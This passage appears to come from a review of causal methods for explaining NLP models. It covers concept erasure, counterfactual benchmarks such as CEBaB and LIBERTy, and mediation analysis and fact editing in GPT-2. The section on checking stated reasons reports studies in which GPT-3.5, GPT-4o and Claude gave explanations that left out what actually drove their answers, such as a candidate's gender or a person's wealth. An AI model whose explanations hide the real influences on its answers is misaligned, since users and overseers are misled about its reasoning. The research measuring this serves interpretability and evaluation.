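The good results for gender and race are also harder to explain than they look. The true effect comes from switching a person's gender, while CausaLM removes information about gender, and these generally give different numbers. Suppose the ordinary classifier gives joy a probability of 0.6 for Sara's sentence and 0.4 for Dan's, and gives the rest to fear. Switching Sara to Dan changes both probabilities by 0.2, for a total of 0.4. A classifier that cannot tell the sentences apart must give both the same output. If it gives joy 0.5, its output differs from the original by a total of 0.2 on each sentence, half the effect of switching. Any other joy probability between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same average difference over the two sentences.

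On this reasoning, removing race alone and completely should have produced an estimate of about 0.17 in the most correlated data. CausaLM's estimate was 0.332, close to the true effect of 0.345. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between removing and switching as a limitation and point to the method's empirical success. But part of that success may come from other differences between the two classifiers that happened to raise the estimate towards the true effect. This objection does not apply to the results for adjectives, because there the true counterpart also removes the concept.

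Fitting a new classifier could cause some of these differences. One way to check is to give BERT the same extra training without the adversarial part, fit a classifier to the result, and measure how far its outputs differ from the original's. Feder and colleagues define this check but do not report its values. They do say that results were very similar when they used that model as the baseline instead of ordinary BERT, which suggests that the extra language training matters little. That comparison still involves two separately fitted classifiers, so it does not isolate the effect of refitting. The low estimate of 0.046 for race makes it unlikely that refitting alone changes much in the mood data, but this is less certain for the electronics reviews.

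Because it refits the classifier, CausaLM estimates how the outputs would have differed if someone had built the classifier on a representation without gender, which can differ from the effect of gender on the original classifier. Suppose joy always goes with a woman's name and the word "sunny" in the training sentences, and the original classifier relies on the name. A new classifier that cannot detect gender would learn to rely on "sunny". The two would agree on all such sentences, so the estimated effect of gender would be zero, even though switching Sara to Dan would have changed the original classifier's output. This estimate may be what a developer choosing between representations needs, but someone who has received a decision from the original classifier wants to know whether gender affected that decision.

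The method can also help developers make classifiers more accurate. Feder and colleagues trained mood classifiers on data in which gender was correlated with mood, then tested them on data in which it was not. Accuracy was 92.4% with the ordinary BERT and 97.1% with the altered one.

### Choosing what to preserve

CausaLM also depends on a causal graph of how the text came about, because the graph determines which concepts to control for. In an example from Feder and colleagues, a patient's depression influences the doctor's recommendation, which influences what the clinical note contains. No representation can remove all information about the depression and keep all information about the recommendation, because the recommendation is evidence of depression. The estimated effect of depression will therefore include its influence through the recommendation, just as the effect of a raise in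 salary included the growth in savings. Feder and colleagues concede that if depression alone determines the recommendation, the method cannot estimate the effect of either.

The experiments test control concepts only lightly. The mood sentences have no further confounders by design, and in the film reviews, adding a second control topic changed the estimates from 0.207 to 0.190, from 0.260 to 0.247 and from 0.605 to 0.607. The main evidence for control concepts is that nullspace projection, which lacks them, produces large overestimates. Feder and colleagues think this lack may be the cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the least correlated data, race had a true effect of 0.014, so even if removing gender had also removed race entirely, that would hardly raise the estimate for gender from 0.086 to 0.313. Nullspace projection also used a different input (a single summary vector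 for each sentence) and a different type of classifier, which probably account for some of the difference in outputs.

Testing whether the altered BERT still encodes a concept is easier. New classifiers trained to predict gender or adjectives from its representations did only slightly better than chance, whereas accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Removal was less thorough for race and topics. Even near-chance accuracy does not prove that a concept is gone, because a different classifier might still predict it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite earlier findings that adversarial training leaves some of the information behind. They also avoided it because retraining BERT changes the model whose behaviour they wanted to explain.

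### Removing directions from a fixed network

Iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, leaves the network's parameters alone. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation h. It does so by taking a weighted sum w·h, so the vector w is the direction along which it detects the concept. Then remove that direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) × w

The classifier now outputs zero for every input. The method then trains another classifier on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

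Elazar and colleagues used this to find out which grammatical information BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer, passed the result to BERT's original output layer, and measured how often it still produced the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy was about 94% beforehand, because in this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict. Removing 264 directions that carried parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, although a probe could predict this property with 85% accuracy, well above the 59% from guessing. Across the six properties they studied, how well a probe could predict a property was almost uncorrelated with how much BERT's accuracy fell when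 it was removed. When they hid the word from BERT, removing parts of speech made it replace many function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate".

The random control is important because removing directions can be very destructive. To remove information about grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 of the representation's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the damage would have occurred whatever information the 738 directions held.

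A direction can also encode more than one concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that under fairly mild conditions the classifier used to remove a concept will rely partly on other features, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Their example is a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender. Suppose its representation has one number for profession and one for gender, and it uses only the sign of the profession number. Two people in the same profession have representations (1, 2) and (1, −2). If profession and gender are correlated in the training data, the gender classifier may learn a slanted direction such as (0.6, 0.8), which still separates these two people correctly. Removing that direction by projection changes the representations to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6,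 −1.2). The first person's profession number has changed sign, so the profession classifier now gives the two people different predictions. An analyst who saw this change would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that projection destroyed more of the useful features as the correlation between concept and label grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. Adversarial training often left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did. Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen even when the adversary predicts the concept no better than chance, because several representations may leave the adversary equally inaccurate, and the one that separates the main labels by the widest margin may still use gender.

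### From removal to replacement

Later methods remove less. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that removing one direction was enough to hide gender from linear classifiers. LEACE (2023) computes the necessary projection in one step. It relies on the result, restated by Lemberger and Saillenfest in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024), that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when each number in the representation has zero covariance with the concept. With two genders, zero covariance means that the average representation is the same for both. Nonlinear classifiers may still find a difference. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove that as well, and again checks for leaks with classifiers trained afterwards.

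Even with more thorough removal, it is unclear what it means for a sentence about a person to have no gender. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods, calls removal ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation. It applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removing a concept with replacing one value of it with another. They scored each method on completeness (how fully it changes the target concept) and selectivity (how little it changes other concepts), then combined the scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. They tested the methods on BERT's choice between a singular and a plural verb after phrases such as "the boy with the keys". At every layer, replacing the value was more reliable than removing the concept,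 though no method was reliable across all layers. They concluded that the worst problems critics had found are specific to removal and don't apply to interventions on representations in general.

Lemberger and Saillenfest use an extended version of CausaLM's mood data and replace the value of gender or race rather than remove it. For gender, they keep the part of a sentence's representation that has no linear relation to gender. They then use a linear regression fitted on sentences about men to predict what the rest would have been if the sentence had been about a man. This avoids refitting BERT and the mood classifier, as well as the mismatch between removing and switching. Where gender was correlated with mood in training, the estimated effect was 0.280 and the true effect was 0.225, on a scale half the size of CausaLM's. For race, the figures were 0.211 and 0.192.

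Where there was no such correlation, the estimated effect of gender was only 0.013, while the true effect was 0.159. The edited sentences used to measure the true effect may partly explain this gap. Changing Sara to Dan can move the output a little in either direction even if the classifier has no consistent response to gender, and averaging absolute changes counts all of these movements. CausaLM's true effects come from the same kind of edit, so they too may include the effect of changing a name.

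*MUtE* (2026) connects the two approaches by deriving removal functions that also determine a replacement for each representation. Its practical version uses the finding that changing a concept often shifts representations by roughly the same amount in the same direction, regardless of the rest of the text.

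## Testing explanations on edited restaurant reviews

Feder and colleagues measured the true effects of gender and race with sentences made from templates, but people don't write reviews from templates. To test explanation methods on ordinary text, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write the counterfactuals for *CEBaB* by hand.

The dataset began with 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking website. A worker received a review and a goal, such as making the service good, and rewrote the review as if only that part of the visit had been different. Each goal set one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown, meaning that the review doesn't mention it. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers labelled each text for the concepts, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits,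 a majority agreed that the concept now had the intended value.

### The effect on one review

A toy example in the paper begins with the four-star review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Editing the review to call the waiter friendly raises the rating to five stars, and editing it to call the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two.

A classifier f reads the review x and gives a probability to each number of stars. The individual concept effect of changing concept C to the value c′ is

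effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here u stands for everything else about this diner and this evening, including how the diner writes. The effect is therefore a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, whereas the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues is an average over all texts. Abraham and colleagues use the worker's version x′ as an approximate counterfactual and compute f(x′) − f(x).

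Suppose the classifier gives one to five stars the probabilities (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) for the original and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) after the waiter becomes friendly. The effect is (0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.3, +0.5). An explanation method has to predict these five numbers without access to the worker's edit. Its error score is the average distance between its predictions and the measured effects, and Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

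- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.
- Cosine distance compares only their directions. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite.
- Normdiff compares only their lengths.

The effect above has length 0.6. A method that predicted half of it would have a cosine distance of 0, and an L2 distance and normdiff of 0.3 each. A method that predicted its opposite would have a perfect normdiff of 0, but a cosine distance of 2 and an L2 distance of 1.2.

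An explanation should describe what the classifier does, even where people would judge differently. Changing service from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.42. For food, the two increases were close, at 1.84 and 1.90. A good explanation of BERT should show that it gives service more weight than people do.

### Another diner's review

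Abraham and colleagues included a baseline so simple that they expected dedicated methods to beat it. To estimate the effect of a friendly waiter, the baseline takes a real review by somebody else that has the wanted labels (good food, good ambiance, good service, nothing about noise), runs the classifier being explained on it, and subtracts that classifier's output for the original review. The substitute might describe a pizza restaurant in another city. A separate classifier predicts the labels, so the baseline doesn't need people to supply them.

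These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | Uses the new value of the concept? | L2 | Cosine | Normdiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real review | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | Yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Nullspace projection | No, only removes the concept | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | No, only removes the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
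| TCAV | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The baseline had the lowest error in size, and its error in direction was within 0.02 of the lowest. S-Learner, which had the lowest L2 error, is nearly as simple. It fits a logistic regression that predicts BERT's output from the four concept labels, then changes one label. The difference of averages, which Feder and colleagues had also tried, doesn't account for confounding, which occurs if, for example, restaurants with good service also tend to have good food.

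Much of the ranking follows from what each method receives as input. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values to concepts, produce the same output whether an edit makes the waiter friendly or removes him from the review. CausaLM and nullspace projection can only remove a concept. BERT's rating rises by 0.89 stars on average when an edit removes a complaint about service and by 1.42 when it replaces the complaint with praise, so a method that can only remove the complaint gets the direction of the second change right but underestimates its size. If the original review doesn't mention service and the edit adds praise, these methods have nothing to remove. This limitation probably explains why nullspace projection had the best cosine distance but a worse normdiff than random guessing.

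CausaLM also did worse here than in its original tests, which required it to estimate only the average size of an effect. Here it has to predict the effect on each review, including its direction. Abraham and colleagues, including Feder, also cut the weight of the adversarial part of the training to a tenth of its former value and controlled for only one other concept.

CEBaB suggests that explanation methods work better when they are closely connected to the original model, since nullspace projection and the baseline both run BERT itself while CausaLM trains a replacement. S-Learner doesn't fit this account well, because it never runs BERT on a changed text or representation.

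The baseline also performs less well than its rank suggests. With an LSTM, an older type of network, CausaLM scored 0.76 on both L2 and normdiff and 1.00 on cosine, the same scores a method would get by always predicting no effect. The baseline's L2 error was higher, at 0.86. The single substitute review it uses differs from the original in many ways besides service, and the noise from these differences can outweigh what the baseline gets right.

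### What the workers changed

Errors in the edits can distort the measured effects. A random sample in the paper includes two versions of one short review. For the version with bad ambiance, a worker wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" For the version meant to leave ambiance unknown, a worker wrote "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The ratings are one star and five stars, and the benchmark attributes the difference to a change in ambiance from negative to unknown. Another edit added a complaint that the place is extremely loud but also removed the original complaint that it is a hotel restaurant.

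Such problems are hard to avoid in a one-sentence review, where most of the text may be about the concept. The labels don't show these problems, because workers checked only the four concepts and the overall rating.

The dataset has two separate edits for each of 176 combinations of a review and a goal. In most cases, the majority ratings of the two edits differed by at most one star. That is fair agreement, but one star is also the average effect of switching service from bad to good. No method could reach zero error here, since even a second worker's edit would not match the first. This affects every method in the comparison, so the size of the errors is more doubtful than the ranking of the methods.

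### Language models as editors

Editing reviews by hand is too slow and expensive for explaining a deployed classifier. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to edit the reviews instead of workers. They specified in the prompt which concept to change and which confounders to keep fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on the workers' edits.

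They compared these rewrites with several ways of choosing a substitute from real reviews. The errors below are averages over the three distances and five classifiers, including BERT and two versions of Llama 2:

| Source of the approximate counterfactual | One text | Ten texts, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on workers' edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
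| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review chosen by a trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Real review with the wanted labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random real review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting roughly halved the error of the simple baseline. A rewrite keeps the lobster, the decor and the diner's style, which a review by someone else cannot do. Averaging over several substitutes helped every method because the accidental differences partly cancel. With ten substitutes, the baseline's errors on BERT fell to 0.68, 0.48 and 0.43. These were lower than any method's errors in the original comparison, although the two experiments used slightly different sets of reviews.

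The trained encoder in the fourth row is a compromise for when calling a language model each time is impractical. Choosing a match is up to 1,000 times faster than making that call. During training, ChatGPT writes correct counterfactuals and deliberately wrong ones. For the lobster review and a change to good service, "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" is wrong because it drops the decor and leaves the waiter rude. The encoder learns to place a review close to its correct counterfactuals and far from the wrong ones, then picks the closest real review with the new value. When the researchers added the workers' own counterfactuals to the candidates, the error fell to 0.09, so the encoder usually found the right text if it was there.

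Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for any explanation method, which they call order-faithfulness. If the method scores one change above another, the first must really have the larger causal effect:

S(C₁) > S(C₂) exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

They prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard if those counterfactuals produce the correct output on average. They also prove that for any method that relies on observed data alone, one can add a hidden confounder that leaves the observed data unchanged, and so construct a world and a classifier for which the method ranks two changes wrongly. Whether ChatGPT's rewrites meet the condition in the first result has to be tested empirically.

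ChatGPT sometimes changed the wrong thing. Gat and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept and discarded rewrites in which a concept that should have stayed fixed had changed. This filter catches a rewrite that drops a remark about decor, but not one that changes the tone or anything else without a label.

What should stay fixed again depends on whether we want a direct or a total effect. In their example, a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. A rewrite that removes the cough should leave the sore throat unchanged if we want the direct effect, but let it improve if we want the total effect.

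Other changes have no neutral version. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from political tweets by asking GPT-4 to change the writer's age, gender or job. When GPT-4 turned a teenage girl into a farmer, "OMG" became "Gosh", her stepmother became "ma", and the incident she described moved to the fields. A classifier may therefore be responding to the dialect or to GPT-4's stereotype of farmers. ChatGPT's rewrites again had the lowest errors, but GPT-4 wrote the rewrites that served as correct answers, so the result partly measures how similarly two OpenAI models write.

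### Counterfactuals from known equations

*LIBERTy*, from January 2026, makes the author part of the causal model, so nobody has to guess what the author would have written. Its creators wrote the model's equations themselves for three tasks: rating job applicants from personal statements, diagnosing patients from posts on a medical forum, and predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses.

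For job applicants, the equation for education is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

with the result limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). The inputs are codes, such as 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Further equations compute work experience, volunteering and other concepts, and finally the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then writes the statement from all the concept values except quality, together with two pieces of background: a persona, with details such as a family anecdote, and a template abstracted from a real statement. GPT-4o always picks its most probable next word, so the same inputs should give the same text.

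One applicant in the dataset is a 41-year-old Black woman with a high-school education. Her codes for race, age and gender are 0, 1 and 0. If her noise term is 0.05, the sum is 0.45, which rounds to 0. The counterfactual in which she is a man keeps the same noise but changes gender to 1, so the sum becomes 0.85, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. GPT-4o then writes a new statement for a man with a degree, using the same persona and template. This procedure follows Pearl's three steps, and the first, recovering the noise, is trivial because the program has recorded it. The equations describe an invented labour market, but they can still be used to test an explanation of a classifier, because the explanation only has to describe how the classifier responds.

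The texts still change in more ways than the concept values do. When the program raises this applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium and leaves the other values alone, the new statement also mentions chances to lead teams and success in "boosting brand visibility", neither of which is in the original. By the benchmark's definition, these additions are effects of her background, because GPT-4o is one of the functions in the causal model. But they look like accidents of wording, and the mention of leading teams may well make a classifier's output more favorable. Such accidents should largely cancel out in an average over many applicants, but they remain in each individual effect.

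Thirteen annotators rated how plausible it was that the same person wrote both texts in a pair, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5. They could find or infer 94% of the concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the personal statements, so the changed concept may not be visible in some pairs.

The benchmark tests explanations of five models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 were trained on the three tasks, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o answered from instructions alone. The table gives each method's average error over the three distances. It also gives order agreement, which is how often the method correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text has the larger effect.

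| Method | Error | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Match chosen by an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on predicted labels (the baseline from 2022) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match chosen by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match chosen by DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewrite by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
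| LEACE (medical posts and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting had been the best method on restaurant reviews, but here it lost to every form of matching. *LIBERTy* attributes this to the source of the correct answers. On the earlier benchmark, those answers were small edits that people had made to short texts. Language models edit in much the same way, so they scored well by imitating people. Here the correct answers come from equations that Gemini doesn't have, so it has no basis for giving this applicant a degree when it changes her gender. This is a good reason to doubt that rewriting had solved the problem, but the new comparison gives matching an advantage. The matching methods choose from 500 texts that the same equations and the same GPT-4o produced, whereas Gemini is given only the text it has to edit. An analyst with real data would seldom have such well-matched candidates.

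The winning method's results also warrant caution. Its encoder is a DeBERTa trained on the task, and its error was only 0.16 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa trained on the task. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, not far below the 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities. On restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues had found that a sentence encoder trained to predict the star rating chose matches that were no better than random ones, so the winning method's advantage may depend on the dataset.

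The errors can have practical consequences. Across all the personal statements, the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings were work experience, education and race. Neither the best matching method nor Gemini's rewrites put race in the top three. Part of race's effect presumably runs through education, which depends on race in the equations.

*LIBERTy* also reports that models answering from instructions were less sensitive to demographic concepts, perhaps because their developers trained them to be. This was true of GPT-4o on job applicants, where changing gender moved its output probabilities by a total of 0.21, compared with 0.43 for DeBERTa. But on the nurse interviews, changing race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.72, more than for any of the other four models. Much of this effect may be indirect, because race influences a nurse's department in the causal model for those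 interviews, and GPT-4o responds strongly to department.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and concept effects can be used to test these explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

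To measure this in general, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions that changed or removed one of them. They then computed two numbers for every concept:

- The causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed question and to the original. This is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.
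- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

Faithfulness here is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. A model is faithful if its explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers and leave out those that don't. With 50 answers per question, individual estimates are noisy, so a statistical model pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

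The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

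GPT-3.5's lead is surprising because it was the oldest and weakest of the three models, but the intervals overlap too much to establish an order. Individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and every explanation referred to the tasks the men were doing. Those tasks had an effect of 0.03, while the men's wealth, which no explanation mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the wealth information, GPT-4o frequently picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that training against harmful answers had made the model cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations did not reveal this. GPT-3.5's explanations left out the influence of social bias more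 often, so its higher score doesn't make them safer to rely on.

In a medical question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) and never her mental state on arrival (effect 0.32).

These results depend on edits that change one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o made some mistakes and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. Suppose a model relies on a patient's low blood pressure but could also infer how ill she is from her collapse. Deleting the blood pressure would then hardly change its answer, and a faithful explanation that cited it would look unfaithful. An explanation that omits a concept with a large effect, as with gender and the nurses, is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, provided the edit changed nothing else.

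The correlation alone can also mislead. For Claude, all three concepts in the bake-sale question had an effect of 0.03, so there was almost no variation for its explanations to match. Its score of 0.45 on that question must come from tiny differences between the effects or from pooling across questions.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies the same two measures to newer models. It calls a concept hidden if its causal effect exceeds its explanation-implied effect by more than one standard deviation, and unsound if the reverse is true. Qwen3.5-27B had 12 hidden and 25 unsound concepts. The paper's removal method reduced the number of hidden concepts to 6, but none of the alternatives reduced it. The method works less well on models whose explanations cite different concepts each time they answer the same question, because about as many new hidden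 concepts appear as it removes.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits the model's intermediate result instead of the question. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns that result into the answer, such as a marking rubric whose points add up to a grade. The model fills in the rubric and gives a grade, the researchers change an entry, and the model grades again. The rule determines what the new grade should be, so nobody has to judge whether an edit changed too much.

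Interventions on a model's representations can also test its stated reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares five language models' activations when they answer directly and when they write out their reasoning first. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The two kinds of answer generally shared many features. But when the researchers switched off the shared features, the drop in the answer's probability varied widely between layers and was largest in the middle-to-late layers.

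## Tracing gender bias through the parts of GPT-2

Editing a text can show how much a change in the input alters a model's output, but not which parts of the network pass the change on. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for those parts in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They used causal mediation analysis, which Pearl had illustrated in 2001 with a drug that affects a disease but also gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator because it lies on one of the causal paths from the drug to the outcome. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin.

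In GPT-2, the prompt corresponds to the drug and a component of the network to the aspirin. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. Vig and colleagues call each number a neuron. Every layer adds to these lists in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, with each head computing how much weight to give each token. Then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The final list for the last token determines the probability of every possible next word.

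### Total, direct and indirect effects

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The measure of bias is the ratio y = p(he) / p(she), here 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y rose to 13.1.

Finding out how much of such a change passes through one neuron takes four runs. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

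| Word in the prompt | Neuron has its value for | p(he) | p(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |
| man | man | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| man | nurse | 35% | 25% | 1.4 |
| nurse | man | 24% | 30% | 0.8 |

Vig and colleagues express each effect as a proportion of the original y:

- The total effect comes from changing the word and letting everything else follow: 2.0 / 0.5 − 1 = 3.
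- The direct effect comes from changing the word but holding the neuron at its value for "nurse": 1.4 / 0.5 − 1 = 1.8.
- The indirect effect comes from keeping "nurse" but giving the neuron its value for "man": 0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6.

For the last two rows, one records the neuron's value in one run and writes it into another run. Researchers now usually call this activation patching, and some use it to test whether a network follows a stated algorithm.

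The total effect measures more than bias. A model that didn't associate nurses with either gender would have y = 1 for the nurse prompt, but if it still had y = 13.1 for "man", its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the effect comes from the link between "man" and "he", which is part of what "man" means, so a neuron with a large indirect effect may encode a word's meaning rather than a stereotype.

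### Where the effects lay

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues put 169 professions into 17 sentence openings, which made 2,873 prompts. They then replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman". The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and 225 in the largest version (1.6 billion). It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random parameters, so the effect comes from training.

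The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the first layer and in the word embedding, the list of numbers that represents the profession at the network's input. Changing 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as changing all of them. This is less striking than it sounds, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as replacing the word, and the embedding contains one thirteenth of the neurons, or about 8%. Changing those 8% would reproduce the full effect in any network with twelve layers of this kind, even an untrained one.

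The evidence for attention heads is better. Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and treated each head's attention from the pronoun to the earlier words as a mediator. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144. The first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, and nothing in the experiment's design favours those layers. One head in layer 5 attended directly to the person who fits the stereotype. However, many heads reduced the effect, so the ten could match the total even though others also mattered.

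Total effects were much smaller on these sentences. On the main dataset, the average was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest version after the researchers dropped sentences with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. With every sentence included, the averages were 0.12 and 0.66. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text word by word, a few heads also accounted for most of the effect. In BERT and similar models, the pattern depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

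### From gender to facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses mediation analysis to study where GPT-2 recalls facts. Its version of the method, causal tracing, needs three runs of the model.

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record all its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that it usually gets the answer wrong.
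3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one state, meaning the list of numbers for one token at one layer, to its value from the first run.

The indirect effect of the state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of the feed-forward networks in several neighbouring layers brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

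Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME. It treats one matrix W in a feed-forward network as a memory that maps a key k, which represents a subject, to a value v, which represents the model's information about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the key k* for the Space Needle and a value v* that makes the model output "Paris". It then changes W so that Wk* = v*, while minimizing the effect on other stored keys.

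In the largest GPT-2, these edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly all of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model still preferred the old answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts.

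### Editing a fact somewhere else

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts individually, all of which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. The correlation between how strongly causal tracing located a fact at layer 6 and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. It should be positive if ROME works by overwriting a stored fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

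One reason for doubt is that ROME's edits worked about equally well at almost every layer, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. On average, they achieved over 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, even though much of the variance remained. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task used in causal tracing.

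These results refute the idea that causal tracing is a good guide to which layer to edit. They also undermine the common argument that if an edit to one part of a network works, the network stores the information there. An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the information, perhaps by overriding what the other layers contribute.

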